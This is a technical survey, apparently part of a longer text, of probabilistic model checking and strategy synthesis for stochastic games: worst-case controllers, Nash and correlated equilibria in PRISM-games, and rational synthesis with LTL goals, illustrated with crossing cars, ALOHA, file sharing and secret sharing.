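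An independent check would catch this. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) attaches a certificate to a controller. The certificate gives each state a number x(s), an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving a safe region. Outside the region, x(s) must be 1. Inside it, x(s) must be at least the expected value of x after the next step, under the controller's own choices and every action of the opponent. Anyone can verify these inequalities one state at a time. In the example, the inequality is x ≥ (1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷)x + 10⁻⁷, which is false for every x below 1/2, so the value 0.0000001 fails the check.

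### An agreement to hold back

Other researchers had designed the electricity-sharing protocol and tested it in simulations. At each time step, a distribution manager contacts one household at random. The probability that the household has a new job to run follows a daily demand curve, and each job lasts between one and four steps. When n jobs are running, each costs n per step, so the total cost per step is n².

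Every household has agreed to the same rule. If the cost is below a limit of 1.5, the household starts its job. If the cost is higher, it starts the job only with an agreed probability, P_start. In the sample model that Šimaitis prints, a new job costs one more than the number of jobs already running, so a household may start a job freely only when nothing else is running.

Chen and colleagues modelled neighbourhoods of 2 to 7 households over three days of 16 steps each. The game for seven households has about 6.2 million states, and checking one property took nearly 18 minutes. In each step, a household running a job scores 1/n, where n is the number of jobs running in the neighbourhood, and the other households score 0.

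If everyone follows the rule, the best P_start is 1 for two households and falls to 0.6 for six or seven, according to Šimaitis. Two households therefore do best with no restraint, and restraint becomes useful as the neighbourhood grows.

Chen and colleagues then allowed a coalition of households to ignore the limit. Households acting alone or in small coalitions had a higher expected value per household than any larger coalition, including the whole neighbourhood. The scoring rewards ignoring the limit. Suppose one job is running when a second household has a job to start. The second household scores nothing if it waits, but if it starts the job it scores 1/2 per step at the expense of its neighbour, whose score drops from 1 to 1/2. The earlier simulations missed this weakness because every simulated household obeyed the limit.

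### What the other households do

The study shows that a lone household can secure its gain if its neighbours keep following the protocol, which is a weaker claim than the double brackets suggest, namely that it can do so whatever its neighbours do. Only members of the coalition may ignore the limit, while the other households still follow the rule and start jobs above it with probability P_start. Šimaitis says this explicitly about a later, repaired version of the protocol, and it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' account of the original version, in which "the set of households C is allowed to deviate". Because the neighbours' behaviour is fixed, the coalition has no opponent and faces an MDP, as the controller did with philosopher 3.

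Šimaitis's sample model differs in letting all three households ignore the limit, so a query for household 1 would treat the other two as its opponents. The published finding can't come from such a game if a coalition's reward is the sum of its members' scores, as Chen and colleagues define it. If one household had a strategy that secured a value v whatever its neighbours did, all the households could use that strategy at once, and each would get at least v. Full collaboration would therefore average at least v per household, so no household could secure more alone than that average.

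The sample model also scores coalitions differently. When n jobs are running, a coalition scores 1/n in total, no matter how many of those jobs belong to its members. Two members running the only two jobs therefore score 1/2 together instead of 1. If the published results used this scoring, it explains part of the advantage of small coalitions.

The study therefore shows that a household gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. A designer needs to know this to judge whether the agreement will last. The study provides little evidence about how a household fares when its neighbours break the rule too. If everyone ignores the limit, the neighbourhood again has no demand management.

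### Cancelling one job per step

Chen and colleagues repaired the protocol by letting the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit. A household that keeps ignoring the limit now risks having its job cancelled. They reran the queries, with the households outside the coalition still following the rule, and the ranking reversed, with full collaboration giving the highest value per household. Small coalitions could no longer secure more by deviating.

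The repair changes the households' incentives but leaves them free to choose, which makes it interesting for an operator. The manager only has to observe the cost and be able to cancel jobs. Chen and colleagues don't specify how it picks the job to cancel. This could matter, because picking at random also punishes households that follow the rule, and a manager that can tell who broke it deters more effectively. The result covers only one kind of misbehaviour, ignoring the limit, in neighbourhoods of up to seven households with one demand curve.

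Designers can also search for exploits by putting the self-interested party inside the brackets. Šimaitis did this for a network in which a requester obtains services from three providers. Each provider computes a trust level,

α · (its own trust) + (1 − α) · (the other providers' average trust),

on a scale from 0 to 10, and serves the requester if the level is at least 5. With α = 0.5, full trust from the other providers contributes 5, which is enough by itself. A provider may then go on serving a requester that never pays it. The strategy that Šimaitis synthesised pays for five services and gets an unlimited number free after that. With α = 0.8, the other providers contribute at most 2, and the attack fails.

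### Sensors that no longer obey

Chen and colleagues' second new case study does assume the full worst case. Three to five sensors have to agree on the best of three targets. An active sensor can explore a random target or compare its preference with another sensor's, and the better or more confident preference usually prevails. The designers control only some of the sensors, and the rest do whatever delays agreement most.

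If the designers lose control of a few sensors, they can still guarantee agreement in a time comparable to the original algorithm's with every sensor working. Šimaitis also examined how well the network recovers after all the sensors settle on the worst target. The failure of one sensor has little effect on recovery, but the failure of more than half has a much larger effect. Šimaitis notes that these figures are upper bounds for real networks, because the analysis assumes that the working sensors know which others are faulty.

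### Specifications that rPATL cannot express

Inside its probability operator, rPATL allows only "next", "until", "until" with a deadline, and formulas derived from these by negation. This rules out G F p (p holds infinitely often) and the requirement that every request eventually gets a reply.

Nesting the brackets doesn't solve this. Take the formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥1 [G ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥1 [F p]],

which looks like "always eventually p". Suppose the coalition is in a state where it can either stay or make a one-way trip through a p-state to a dead end. As long as it stays, it could still reach p, so the formula holds. Yet p can occur at most once. The formula is too weak because the inner brackets allow the coalition to switch to a new strategy at any point, without having to carry on from there.

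Conjunctions have a similar weakness. A coalition may have one strategy that finishes a task with probability 0.9 and another that stays within budget with probability 0.9, but no single strategy that achieves both. Šimaitis extends rPATL to require a single strategy for several objectives, but the games are then no longer always determined, and a coalition may need infinite memory to win.

For full LTL, the operator can translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton and solve the game on the product of the model and the automaton. Both players then have parity objectives, and neither needs memory beyond the product state, so the controller needs no more memory than in an MDP. The threshold problem for these games is in both NP and coNP, and Baier, Cauquil and colleagues cite a randomised subexponential-time algorithm for it. Both bounds depend on the size of the product, which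 can be far larger than the model if the formula is long. Chen and colleagues also prove membership in NP and coNP for rPATL without one of its reward operators, and there the model does not have to be combined with an automaton.

Software for these games is scarce. In 2026, PRISM-games, the tool that grew out of Chen and colleagues' work, still supported reachability and safety objectives but not parity objectives. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to find a controller, though it may not find the best one, and then solve the remaining MDP to compute what that controller guarantees. Computing the certificates for games with about 30,000 states took roughly a minute, not counting the learning.

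In *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Niu and Clark (2019) use a Rabin automaton to synthesise a controller for a delivery drone on a grid of 400 cells. The drone has to visit three destinations in order, return home and stay there, without ever hitting an obstacle. An attacker interferes with its control signal. The attacker knows the controller's policy, including its probabilities, but can't see the chosen action because both act at the same time. Each update therefore finds the best randomised action against the attacker's most damaging reply. The product game has 2,000 states, and the controller took 45 seconds to compute.

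From one starting point, this controller satisfies the formula with probability 0.668 under attack, compared with 0.362 for a controller that Niu and Clark synthesised without considering the attacker. The second controller does worse from all eight starting points they tested. From the hardest, its probability is 0.170, compared with 0.489 for the first. Their table compares the controllers only under attack, so it doesn't show how much worse the first controller does than the second when there is no attack.

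*Stochastic Game Logic* (Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, 2007) defines a more expressive logic, with Rabin automata, in which a strategy stays in force inside nested formulas until its players choose a new one. Formulas can therefore describe how one agent can respond to another's strategy. Model checking for this logic is undecidable if strategies may depend on history, even with a single agent. It is PSPACE-complete if the named players must use memoryless deterministic strategies.

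### What a worst-case proof still assumes

Worst-case synthesis makes no assumptions about the other agent's motives, so the operator cannot count on any help that agent might give. In the delegation game, the operator therefore accepts 0.7 instead of 0.95. In the dining philosophers example, the worst-case value is 0 for every controller, so worst-case synthesis gives the operator no basis for choosing between them.

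The bound covers only the actions in the model, so a modeller who isn't sure whether the agent can take an action should include it. Adding an action can lower the worst-case value but can't raise it, because the minimum is then taken over more options.

A modeller can easily leave out a real action, as in Šimaitis's sample sensor model. Šimaitis disabled the line that would let an active sensor do nothing, so a faulty sensor has to explore or communicate whenever its turn comes. It also can't lie about its preferred target, because the model determines the outcome of each comparison from the true qualities and confidence levels. The worst case therefore doesn't include a sensor that goes silent or sends false reports. Niu and Clark's attacker can shift each component of the control signal by at most 0.2, while the controller can use up to 0.3, and the proof doesn't cover a stronger attacker.

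The model's states also have to include anything that affects what the agent can do later. If an agent can install a back door on Monday and use it on Friday, the states must include whether the back door exists. The probabilities of chance events matter too, because the worst case is calculated over the agent's choices with those probabilities held fixed. Niu and Clark estimate theirs by simulating the drone's movements, so the 0.668 applies to the estimated model.

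All these methods also assume that the controller sees the full state. Suppose an agent puts a fault into one of two modules, and the operator has time to repair only one. Repairing the right module succeeds with probability 0.9. The worst-case probability of success is therefore 0.9 if the operator can see where the fault is, but at most 0.45 if it can't, which it achieves by choosing a module at random with equal probability. A tool for games with full observation returns 0.9 even when the fault is hidden, along with a controller that the operator can't use because its choice depends on the fault's location.

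Hidden information also affects what any tool can compute. A controller that can't see the state has to rely on its past observations, which it can summarise as a belief, a probability distribution over the system's possible states. A model with finitely many states can produce infinitely many beliefs, so the controller may need unlimited memory.

Partial information makes the problem hard even without an opponent. If a controller observes nothing and faces only chance, its strategy amounts to a fixed sequence of actions. Deciding whether some sequence reaches the target with probability above 1/2 is a version of the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, which is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Games with an opponent include this case, so they are at least as hard. Chen and colleagues left strategies with partial information to future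 work.

An operator can make the problem decidable again by setting a deadline or limiting the controller to a fixed number of memory modes. The operator can then check the resulting controller against an opponent that sees everything. This check is an ordinary MDP problem and gives a valid bound. But if a search with ten memory modes finds no controller that meets the threshold, one with eleven might still exist.

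## Cars at a crossing and users of a radio channel, assumed to play an equilibrium

A worst-case proof covers even an agent that would harm itself just to thwart the operator, but an agent with its own goals usually has no reason to do that. If the operator knows what the agent wants, they can look for a pair of strategies that each side would keep to, given the other's. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) added this kind of synthesis to PRISM-games for games in which all players act at the same time.

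Their queries put a colon inside the double brackets:

⟨⟨operator : agent⟩⟩max=? (P[F task₁] + P[F task₂])

Each side now has its own objective, here to finish its own task, so the agent is no longer either an obedient partner or an enemy. An objective can be the probability of a "next" or "until" formula or an expected reward. Goals in full LTL need other methods. The tool returns the sum of both sides' values in an equilibrium and can also return the strategies.

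### Equilibria and how to choose among them

Write Eₛ(Xᵢ; σ) for player i's expected payoff from state s when all players follow the strategies σ. These strategies form a subgame-perfect ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every state s and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

Eₛ(Xᵢ; σ) ≥ Eₛ(Xᵢ; σ with σᵢ′ in place of σᵢ) − ε.

In other words, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, whatever state the game is in. Setting ε = 0 gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium from the delegation game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues allow a small ε for objectives without a deadline, because it was not known whether exact equilibria always exist for such objectives.

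In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added correlated equilibria, in which the players share a random signal, like a traffic light. The signal draws a joint action from a known distribution and assigns each player its action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from its assigned action while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round.

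A single game can have a huge number of equilibria. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) reports 523,251 in a test game with two players and 12 actions each. PRISM-games can select either the equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs (social welfare) or the one with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest players' payoffs (social fairness).

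### Three cars at a crossing

Three cars reach a crossing together, and each can proceed or yield. Car 2's path crosses both of the others, while cars 1 and 3 can proceed at the same time without a crash. The 2022 paper on correlated equilibria gives these payoffs:

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Payoffs of cars 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| proceeds | proceeds | proceeds | −1000, −1000, −100 |
| proceeds | proceeds | yields | −1000, −100, −5 |
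| proceeds | yields | proceeds | 5, −5, 5 |
| proceeds | yields | yields | 5, −5, −5 |
| yields | proceeds | proceeds | −5, −1000, −100 |
| yields | proceeds | yields | −5, 5, −5 |
| yields | yields | proceeds | −5, −5, 5 |
| yields | yields | yields | −10, −10, −10 |

Two equilibria involve no randomisation. In one, car 2 yields and the others proceed, with payoffs (5, −5, 5). Car 2 would lose 995 by proceeding, and each of the others would lose 10 by yielding. In the other, car 2 proceeds and the others yield, with payoffs (−5, 5, −5). The first equilibrium has the highest social welfare, with payoffs that sum to 5.

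In the fairest Nash equilibrium, every car does worse than in either of the other two equilibria. Car 1 always yields, car 2 yields with probability 0.864 and car 3 with probability 0.985, and their payoffs are about −9.25, −9.93 and −9.32. All three cars sit and wait about 85% of the time, and cars 2 and 3 crash about once in 500 encounters. If a shared signal, a fair coin flip, decides whether car 2 goes or the other two go, each car's expected payoff rises to 0.

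Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities p of the eight rows in the table. For each player, each action a that the signal may assign and each alternative b, the condition is

Σ p(row) · (payoff from a − payoff from b) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the rows in which the player is assigned a, and the other players' actions stay the same. All these conditions are linear in p, so a linear program finds the equilibrium with the best welfare. With three or more players, the conditions for a Nash equilibrium multiply unknown probabilities together, and the problem is no longer linear. For a three-player test game with four actions each, Kwiatkowska and colleagues needed 598.5 seconds to find the welfare-best Nash equilibrium and 0.08 seconds for the correlated one.

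### A reckless driver

Suppose car 2's payoff when all three cars proceed is −4.5 instead of −1000. Car 2 then gains 0.5 by proceeding when the other two do, so (5, −5, 5) is no longer an equilibrium. The welfare-best Nash equilibrium becomes (−5, 5, −5). Cars 1 and 3 now have to yield, although their own payoffs for each outcome have not changed.

If cars 1 and 3 plan with the original table when car 2 is the reckless driver, they proceed. Car 2 also proceeds, whether it is responding to their actions or playing its equilibrium strategy in the true game. Car 1 then receives −1000, car 2 receives −4.5 and car 3 receives −100.

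The change to car 2's payoff is large, but a small error is also enough if it crosses the threshold, which is −5 here. The same is true in the delegation game.

The example also shows that a small ε limits how much a player can gain by deviating from an ε-equilibrium, but not how much the others can lose as a result. With ε = 0.5, "car 2 yields and the others proceed" still counts as an equilibrium with the reckless driver, because car 2 gains only 0.5 by deviating. But car 1 loses 1,005 when car 2 deviates.

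Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the welfare-best correlated equilibrium stays the same with the reckless driver. This can only be approximately true. If the signal always told car 2 to yield and the others to proceed, car 2 would know this and proceed for the extra 0.5. A small change to the signal deters it. About once in 2,000 draws, the signal tells car 1 to yield as well, and if car 2 proceeds then, it crashes into car 3 alone and still loses 1,000. Car 1 obeys when told to yield because, in a few much rarer draws, car 2 is the one that proceeds. The sum of payoffs falls only from 5 to about 4.995. A signal can therefore get even this driver to obey, provided its designer knows the driver's payoffs.

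### A matrix game in every state

The crossing is a single decision. In a game with many states, the tool solves a small game like this in each of them. Let vₙ(s, i) be player i's value in state s with n steps left. For each joint action a, the tool computes

uᵢ(a) = Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · vₙ₋₁(s′, i),

where the sum runs over successor states s′. It then finds the preferred equilibrium of the game with payoffs uᵢ, and the players' payoffs in that equilibrium become vₙ(s, i). If the objectives have deadlines, the tool starts at the last step and works backwards, which gives exact values. This is backward induction. Without deadlines, it uses value iteration.

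Slotted ALOHA, a protocol for sharing a radio channel, divides time into slots. If k users send in the same slot, each packet gets through with probability q/k. After a failure, a user waits a random number of slots, chosen from a range that grows with repeated failures.

Suppose two users have one packet each, with two slots left and q = 0.9. At most one packet can get through per slot, and a user whose first attempt fails is ready to try again in the second slot with probability 1/2. In the last slot, every user who is ready and still has a packet sends it, because waiting gains nothing. A lone sender succeeds with probability 0.9. If both users send, each succeeds with probability 0.45.

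Now go back one slot. If user 1 sends and user 2 waits, user 1 succeeds by the deadline with probability

0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.9225.

The second term covers a failed first attempt followed by a successful retry in competition with user 2. User 2 succeeds with probability

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · (0.5 · 0.45 + 0.5 · 0.9) = 0.8775.

The other entries follow in the same way. Each cell gives user 1's probability first.

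| | User 2 sends | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 sends** | 0.686, 0.686 | 0.923, 0.878 |
| **User 1 waits** | 0.878, 0.923 | 0.45, 0.45 |

If user 2 only wants to block user 1, user 1's best strategy is to send in the first slot with probability 0.644, which guarantees a success probability of 0.754. In each of the two equilibria with the highest welfare, one user sends first and the other waits. The first user succeeds with probability 0.923 and the second with probability 0.878, so even the second does much better than the worst-case value.

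In the fairest Nash equilibrium, the users get none of this gain. Each user sends in the first slot with probability 0.712, so they often collide, and each succeeds with probability 0.754, the same as against an enemy. If they toss a coin to decide who goes first, each succeeds with probability 0.9.

### The full ALOHA study

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, found the same pattern in larger models. In a model with three users and a deadline, they first let users 2 and 3 work together against user 1. User 1's best strategy is then to choose at random when to send, and to send for certain only once the others have sent their packets or the deadline is close.

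When each side instead wants to get its own packets through, the equilibrium strategies spread the packets over different slots. The benefit depends on the time available, and in the last slot the users gain nothing by cooperating. If all three still have a packet then and q = 0.9, they all send and each succeeds with probability 0.3, which is also user 1's worst case at that point.

The researchers also had each user minimise its expected time to send. The welfare-best equilibrium is then a queue in which users try one at a time, and a user who fails waits until all the remaining users have tried before trying again. No user gains by jumping the queue, because a collision makes failure more likely and a user who fails has to wait. Expected time is shortest for the first user in the queue and longest for the last.

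The fair correlated equilibrium replaces the fixed order with a random signal. The signal is at first equally likely to pick any user, and later more likely to pick users who have had fewer chances to send. All users then have the same expected time, and the total differs from the welfare-best total by less than 2%. For two users, the fair Nash equilibrium has a noticeably worse total, because the users can't coordinate and sometimes collide.

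### Two robots swapping corners

The 2020 paper reports exact figures for the gain in a study of two robots that start in opposite corners of a square grid. Each robot's goal is to reach the other's starting corner without a crash. A move goes off course with probability 0.25.

| Grid | Robot 1's worst-case value | Each robot's value at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
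| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

With no deadline, the robots can take as long as they need to avoid each other. Treating the other robot as an enemy is less of a disadvantage on a larger grid, where there is more room to get past it.

A robot can only move towards its own goal, so even in the worst case an enemy can't block a corridor by stopping in it. Without a deadline, equilibrium synthesis needs a restriction like this, because value iteration may not converge unless every objective is settled with probability 1, whatever the players do. In the dining philosophers problem, a philosopher who may hold a fork forever breaks this condition, so the modeller would have to add a deadline.

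Value iteration has the same precision problem here as in worst-case synthesis. But when Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed ε for the strategies they obtained without deadlines, they got 0 in every case.

### What the operator has to know

Computing an equilibrium value requires knowing the agent's payoffs, at least well enough to rank its options in every state. Designers can sometimes choose rules that leave more room for error in estimating these payoffs. *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020) analyses a protocol by Halpern and Teague for three players who each hold a share of a secret. Each player wants to learn the secret and prefers that fewer of the others learn it.

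In every round, each player privately tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. If all three coins land heads, the players exchange their shares and everyone learns the secret. A player who withholds its share in that case learns the secret alone. But the player can't tell this case from one in which both other coins landed tails. If it withholds its share then, the others notice and the protocol ends with nobody learning anything. Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 2, everyone learning it is worth 1 and nobody learning it is worth 0. Cheating then has an expected payoff of

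2α² / (α² + (1 − α)²),

which is more than 1 only if α is above 0.5.

At α = 0.3, a player would gain from cheating only if learning the secret alone were worth more than about 6.4, so the designer can underestimate that value threefold without making cheating worthwhile. A lower α slows the protocol, though, because honest players need three heads, which takes 1/α³ rounds on average, or 8 rounds at α = 0.5 and 37 at α = 0.3.

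Knowing the payoffs of the agent, or of anyone else in the system, helps only if they act on them. Santos replaced one of the honest players with a faulty one that sends or computes wrong values with probability 0.2. The remaining rational player then cheats once α is above 0.4, so it would cheat if a designer had chosen α = 0.45 on the assumption that the third player was reliable.

The players also have to expect the same equilibrium. In the two-slot ALOHA example, two equilibria tie for the highest welfare, each with a sum of 1.8, so the criterion doesn't determine which device sends first. The version of PRISM-games in the 2020 paper breaks such ties in favour of player 1. Suppose two operators each run the tool with their own device as player 1. Both devices then send in the first slot, and each succeeds with probability 0.686, less than the 0.754 that either could have secured alone.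 If both wait instead, the probability is 0.45. Both outcomes can occur even when the payoffs are correct and the players are rational. A shared signal would prevent the clash, but only if both devices receive it and each expects the other to follow it.

Ties in an agent's own payoffs cause a related problem. Once one player has reached its goal, the two-player algorithm computes the rest of the game as if both players were maximising the second player's chance of reaching its own. This is consistent with equilibrium because the first player has nothing left to gain, but that player would also lose nothing by refusing to help. For example, an agent that has finished its own job may still hold a lock on a file the operator needs. Releasing the lock and keeping it are equally good for the agent, so both are consistent with equilibrium, but the computed value assumes that the agent releases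 it. That is a strong assumption about an agent that shares only some of the operator's objectives.

Finally, "welfare-best" describes the equilibrium chosen in each state, given the values already computed for later states. Together, these choices may not form the best equilibrium of the whole game. Players could sometimes sustain more cooperation early on if they expected defection to be punished with a worse equilibrium later, but choosing the best equilibrium state by state rules out that threat.

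### Why assume an equilibrium, and how to check the downside

Santos argues that treating other agents as enemies is often too strong an assumption, because rational agents may benefit from cooperating, and that equilibrium strategies have the advantage of stability. Stability matters when the agent can observe the controller and adapt to it, as philosopher 3 might. If the operator has modeled the agent's payoffs correctly, an agent in an equilibrium has no reason to change its strategy, even after reading the operator's entire controller.

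In some systems an enemy is implausible. The second 2022 paper describes two aircraft on a possible collision course, whose pilots choose their accelerations on the advice of neural networks. With equilibrium strategies, the aircraft reach a safe separation within a shorter time horizon, which an analysis that treats the other pilot as an attacker does not show. Across the case studies in the 2020 paper, at least one player does better under equilibrium play than under worst-case play, and in almost all of them neither does worse.

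An operator who accepts this argument can still compute the worst result if it is wrong. Once the operator's equilibrium strategy is fixed, only the agent has choices left, so the game becomes an MDP. The minimum value of the operator's objective in that MDP is what the strategy guarantees whatever the agent does, and computing it requires no information about the agent's payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do a similar computation, but they fix one side's worst-case strategy and find the best and worst results for the other side.

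The table compares the floor with the equilibrium value and the worst-case value. Car 1's worst-case value is −9.93, which it achieves by yielding about 99.5% of the time.

| Strategy | Equilibrium value | Floor | Worst-case value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate the task | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Send in the first slot | 0.923 | 0.686 | 0.754 | 0.29 |
| Wait for the second slot | 0.878 | 0.45 | 0.754 | 0.71 |
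| Car 1 proceeds | 5 | −1000 | −9.93 | 0.985 |

The last column asks how likely the other players must be to keep to the equilibrium for the strategy to beat the worst-case value on average, if they do their worst otherwise. It equals

(worst-case value − floor) / (equilibrium value − floor).

On the radio channel, sending first is a reasonable bet even if the other user is more likely than not to be hostile. At the crossing, Car 1 should proceed only if it is at least 98.5% sure it can trust the other drivers.

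A second useful number is the agent's margin, the amount it would lose by switching from its equilibrium action to its next-best one. In the delegation game, the agent's margin for helping is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the original crossing, car 2's margin for yielding is 995. An operator who thinks their estimate of the agent's payoffs could be off by more than the margin shouldn't rely on the equilibrium value. A large margin offers less protection if the agent could be of a different kind, like the reckless driver, and the floor then matters more. Both the floor and the margin are calculated as if the model's chance probabilities were exact, and computing equilibria when those are uncertain is harder.

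## Agents that pursue their own temporal goals

An agent that runs indefinitely may have a goal that the equilibrium queries in PRISM-games can't express, such as getting access to a shared resource again and again. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, let every agent have a goal in full LTL. The operator writes a specification φ₀ for the system and a formula φᵢ for the goal of each other agent i. The algorithm returns a controller for the system and a suggested strategy for each of the other agents, such that

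- φ₀ holds if everyone follows these strategies;
- once the controller is fixed, the suggested strategies form an equilibrium among the other agents.

The model has no randomness, so the strategies produce a single run. An agent's payoff is 1 if that run satisfies its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The second condition doesn't apply to the operator, who commits to the controller and doesn't have to play a best response.

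### Tit for tat on a two-node network

Fisman and colleagues' example is a file-sharing network with two nodes. The operator runs node 0, and someone else runs node 1. In each step, node i chooses whether to try to upload (uᵢ) and whether to try to download (dᵢ), and a download works only if the other node is uploading. Each node wants to download infinitely often and gains nothing by uploading:

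φ₀ = G F (d₀ ∧ u₁)  φ₁ = G F (d₁ ∧ u₀)

Worst-case synthesis finds no controller for φ₀, because node 1 might never upload. An operator who knows φ₁ can use tit for tat. Node 0 uploads in the first step, then uploads exactly when node 1 uploaded in the previous step. It tries to download in every step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 uploads | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
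| Node 0 uploads | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

If node 1 stops uploading for good, node 0 stops one step later, and φ₁ fails. Node 1 can therefore reach its goal only by uploading infinitely often. Node 0 is always ready to download, so φ₀ then holds too. If both nodes use tit for tat, they upload at every step, and neither can gain by changing its strategy.

The result doesn't specify how often node 0 gets to download. Node 1 could upload once every million steps and still reach its own goal.

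### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Suppose node 0 always uploads and always tries to download. Node 1 can then reach its goal whether it uploads or not. This controller, together with the suggestion that node 1 upload in every step, satisfies Fisman and colleagues' definition because node 1 has no reason to deviate. But node 1 has no reason to follow the suggestion either, and if it never uploads, φ₀ fails.

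Later work therefore distinguishes two problems. Let σ₀ be the controller and τ the strategies of the other agents.

- Cooperative: is there a σ₀ and *some* τ such that τ is an equilibrium given σ₀, and φ₀ holds?
- Non-cooperative: is there a σ₀ such that φ₀ holds for *every* τ that is an equilibrium given σ₀?

Tit for tat solves both problems, while unconditional uploading solves only the cooperative one. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017) point out in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* that a cooperative solution guarantees nothing if the agents play a different equilibrium.

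The cooperative version suits a designer whose proposal the other agents have reason to adopt. Fisman and colleagues give the example of standards from bodies such as IEEE, where programmers expect their programs to interact with others that follow the same standard. Koide, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Probabilistic Strategies*, consider this version optimistic because a real system can rarely suggest strategies to the agents around it. The non-cooperative version suits an operator better when the AI agent need not accept a proposal.

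With only one other agent, the cooperative and non-cooperative versions differ only in how they treat ties. Koide and colleagues note that chance lets a yes-or-no goal represent any payoff between 0 and 1, so the delegation game fits this framework. For example, if the agent's goal is to receive a bonus, and it does so with probability 1 if it helps and 0.6 if it diverts, then helping is its only best response. Both versions then guarantee a success probability of 0.95. If the agent gets the bonus either way, the cooperative version still guarantees 0.95, but the non-cooperative version guarantees only 0.7.

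A controller can also pass the non-cooperative test only because no rational response to it exists, as Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) point out in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*. They show that this can happen in games where agents maximise a long-run average reward, and propose testing the controller against responses that are as close to rational as possible. It can also happen with simple temporal goals if agents move at the same time and can't randomise. Suppose one agent tampers with one of two logs and another audits one of them. The auditor wants to pick the tampered log, and the tamperer wants the auditor to pick the other one. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently, so there is no equilibrium. Any claim about every equilibrium is then true, including the claim that the system crashes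 in every equilibrium.

### A second formula for every kind of behaviour

Fisman and colleagues suggest that the operator can also write a second formula, φ₀′, which the same controller must satisfy no matter what the other agents do. Typically φ₀ implies φ₀′, so the second formula contains the part of the specification that should hold even if the other agents aren't rational.

On the file-sharing network, the operator might choose

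φ₀′ = G (¬u₁ → X ¬u₀),

which forbids node 0 to upload right after a step in which node 1 didn't. To follow the usual pattern, the operator would add this condition to φ₀ as well. Tit for tat satisfies φ₀′ against any behaviour, so node 0 never uploads more than once more than node 1 does. Unconditional uploading violates φ₀′ as soon as node 1 skips a step.

The second formula can only contain what the controller can enforce alone. "Node 0 downloads infinitely often" doesn't qualify, because node 1 can prevent it. When the model includes chance, the corresponding requirement is a minimum probability, which the next section combines with expected performance.

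### Rational verification and EVE

Rational verification checks whether a temporal formula holds in some or every equilibrium of a system. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). The user describes the agents in a modelling language and gives each an LTL goal. EVE can check whether a Nash equilibrium exists and whether a formula holds in some or all equilibria, and it can synthesise equilibrium strategies. The audit example shows why an operator should run the existence check first.

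To find equilibria, one can look for a run on which no losing agent could do better by deviating. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) states this condition precisely for a restricted class of goals. If an agent whose goal fails on the run changes its action at any step, the game must move to a state from which the other agents can together prevent that goal forever. Agents whose goals hold have nothing to gain, so the condition ignores them. EVE computes the states from which the others can prevent an agent's goal by solving parity games.

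On the file-sharing network, "nobody ever uploads" meets this condition. Both goals fail, and neither node can change that alone because each needs the other to upload. If both nodes can choose their strategies freely, φ₀ therefore holds in some equilibria but not in every one. If node 0 commits to tit for tat, φ₀ holds in every remaining equilibrium. An operator who has already chosen a controller should build it into the model before checking what holds in every equilibrium. Brice and colleagues do this by adding the controller's memory to the game's states and removing the moves it wouldn't make.

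Some Nash equilibria rely on punishments that the other agents would have no reason to carry out. Including them makes it easier for a formula to hold in some equilibrium and harder for it to hold in every equilibrium. A formula that holds in every Nash equilibrium also holds in every subgame-perfect one, so checking all Nash equilibria is the more conservative test.

### The cost of temporal goals

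Fisman and colleagues prove that cooperative rational synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. The running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the input, and no algorithm avoids this in the worst case. Ordinary LTL synthesis against a hostile environment has the same complexity. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi prove that the non-cooperative version is 2EXPTIME-complete too, and study goals that can be satisfied to different degrees.

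Simpler goals reduce the cost. General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is the part of LTL that contains formulas of the form

(G F ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F ψₘ) → (G F χ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F χₙ),

where each ψ and χ describes a single state. In words, if certain conditions recur forever, certain others do too. Both nodes' goals fit this form with nothing on the left. An operator can often make other goals fit by adding a flag to the model. For example, "every request gets a reply" becomes "infinitely often, no request is pending". The 2022 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues gives these results for finding an equilibrium that satisfies the specification:

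| Agents' goals | Specification | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
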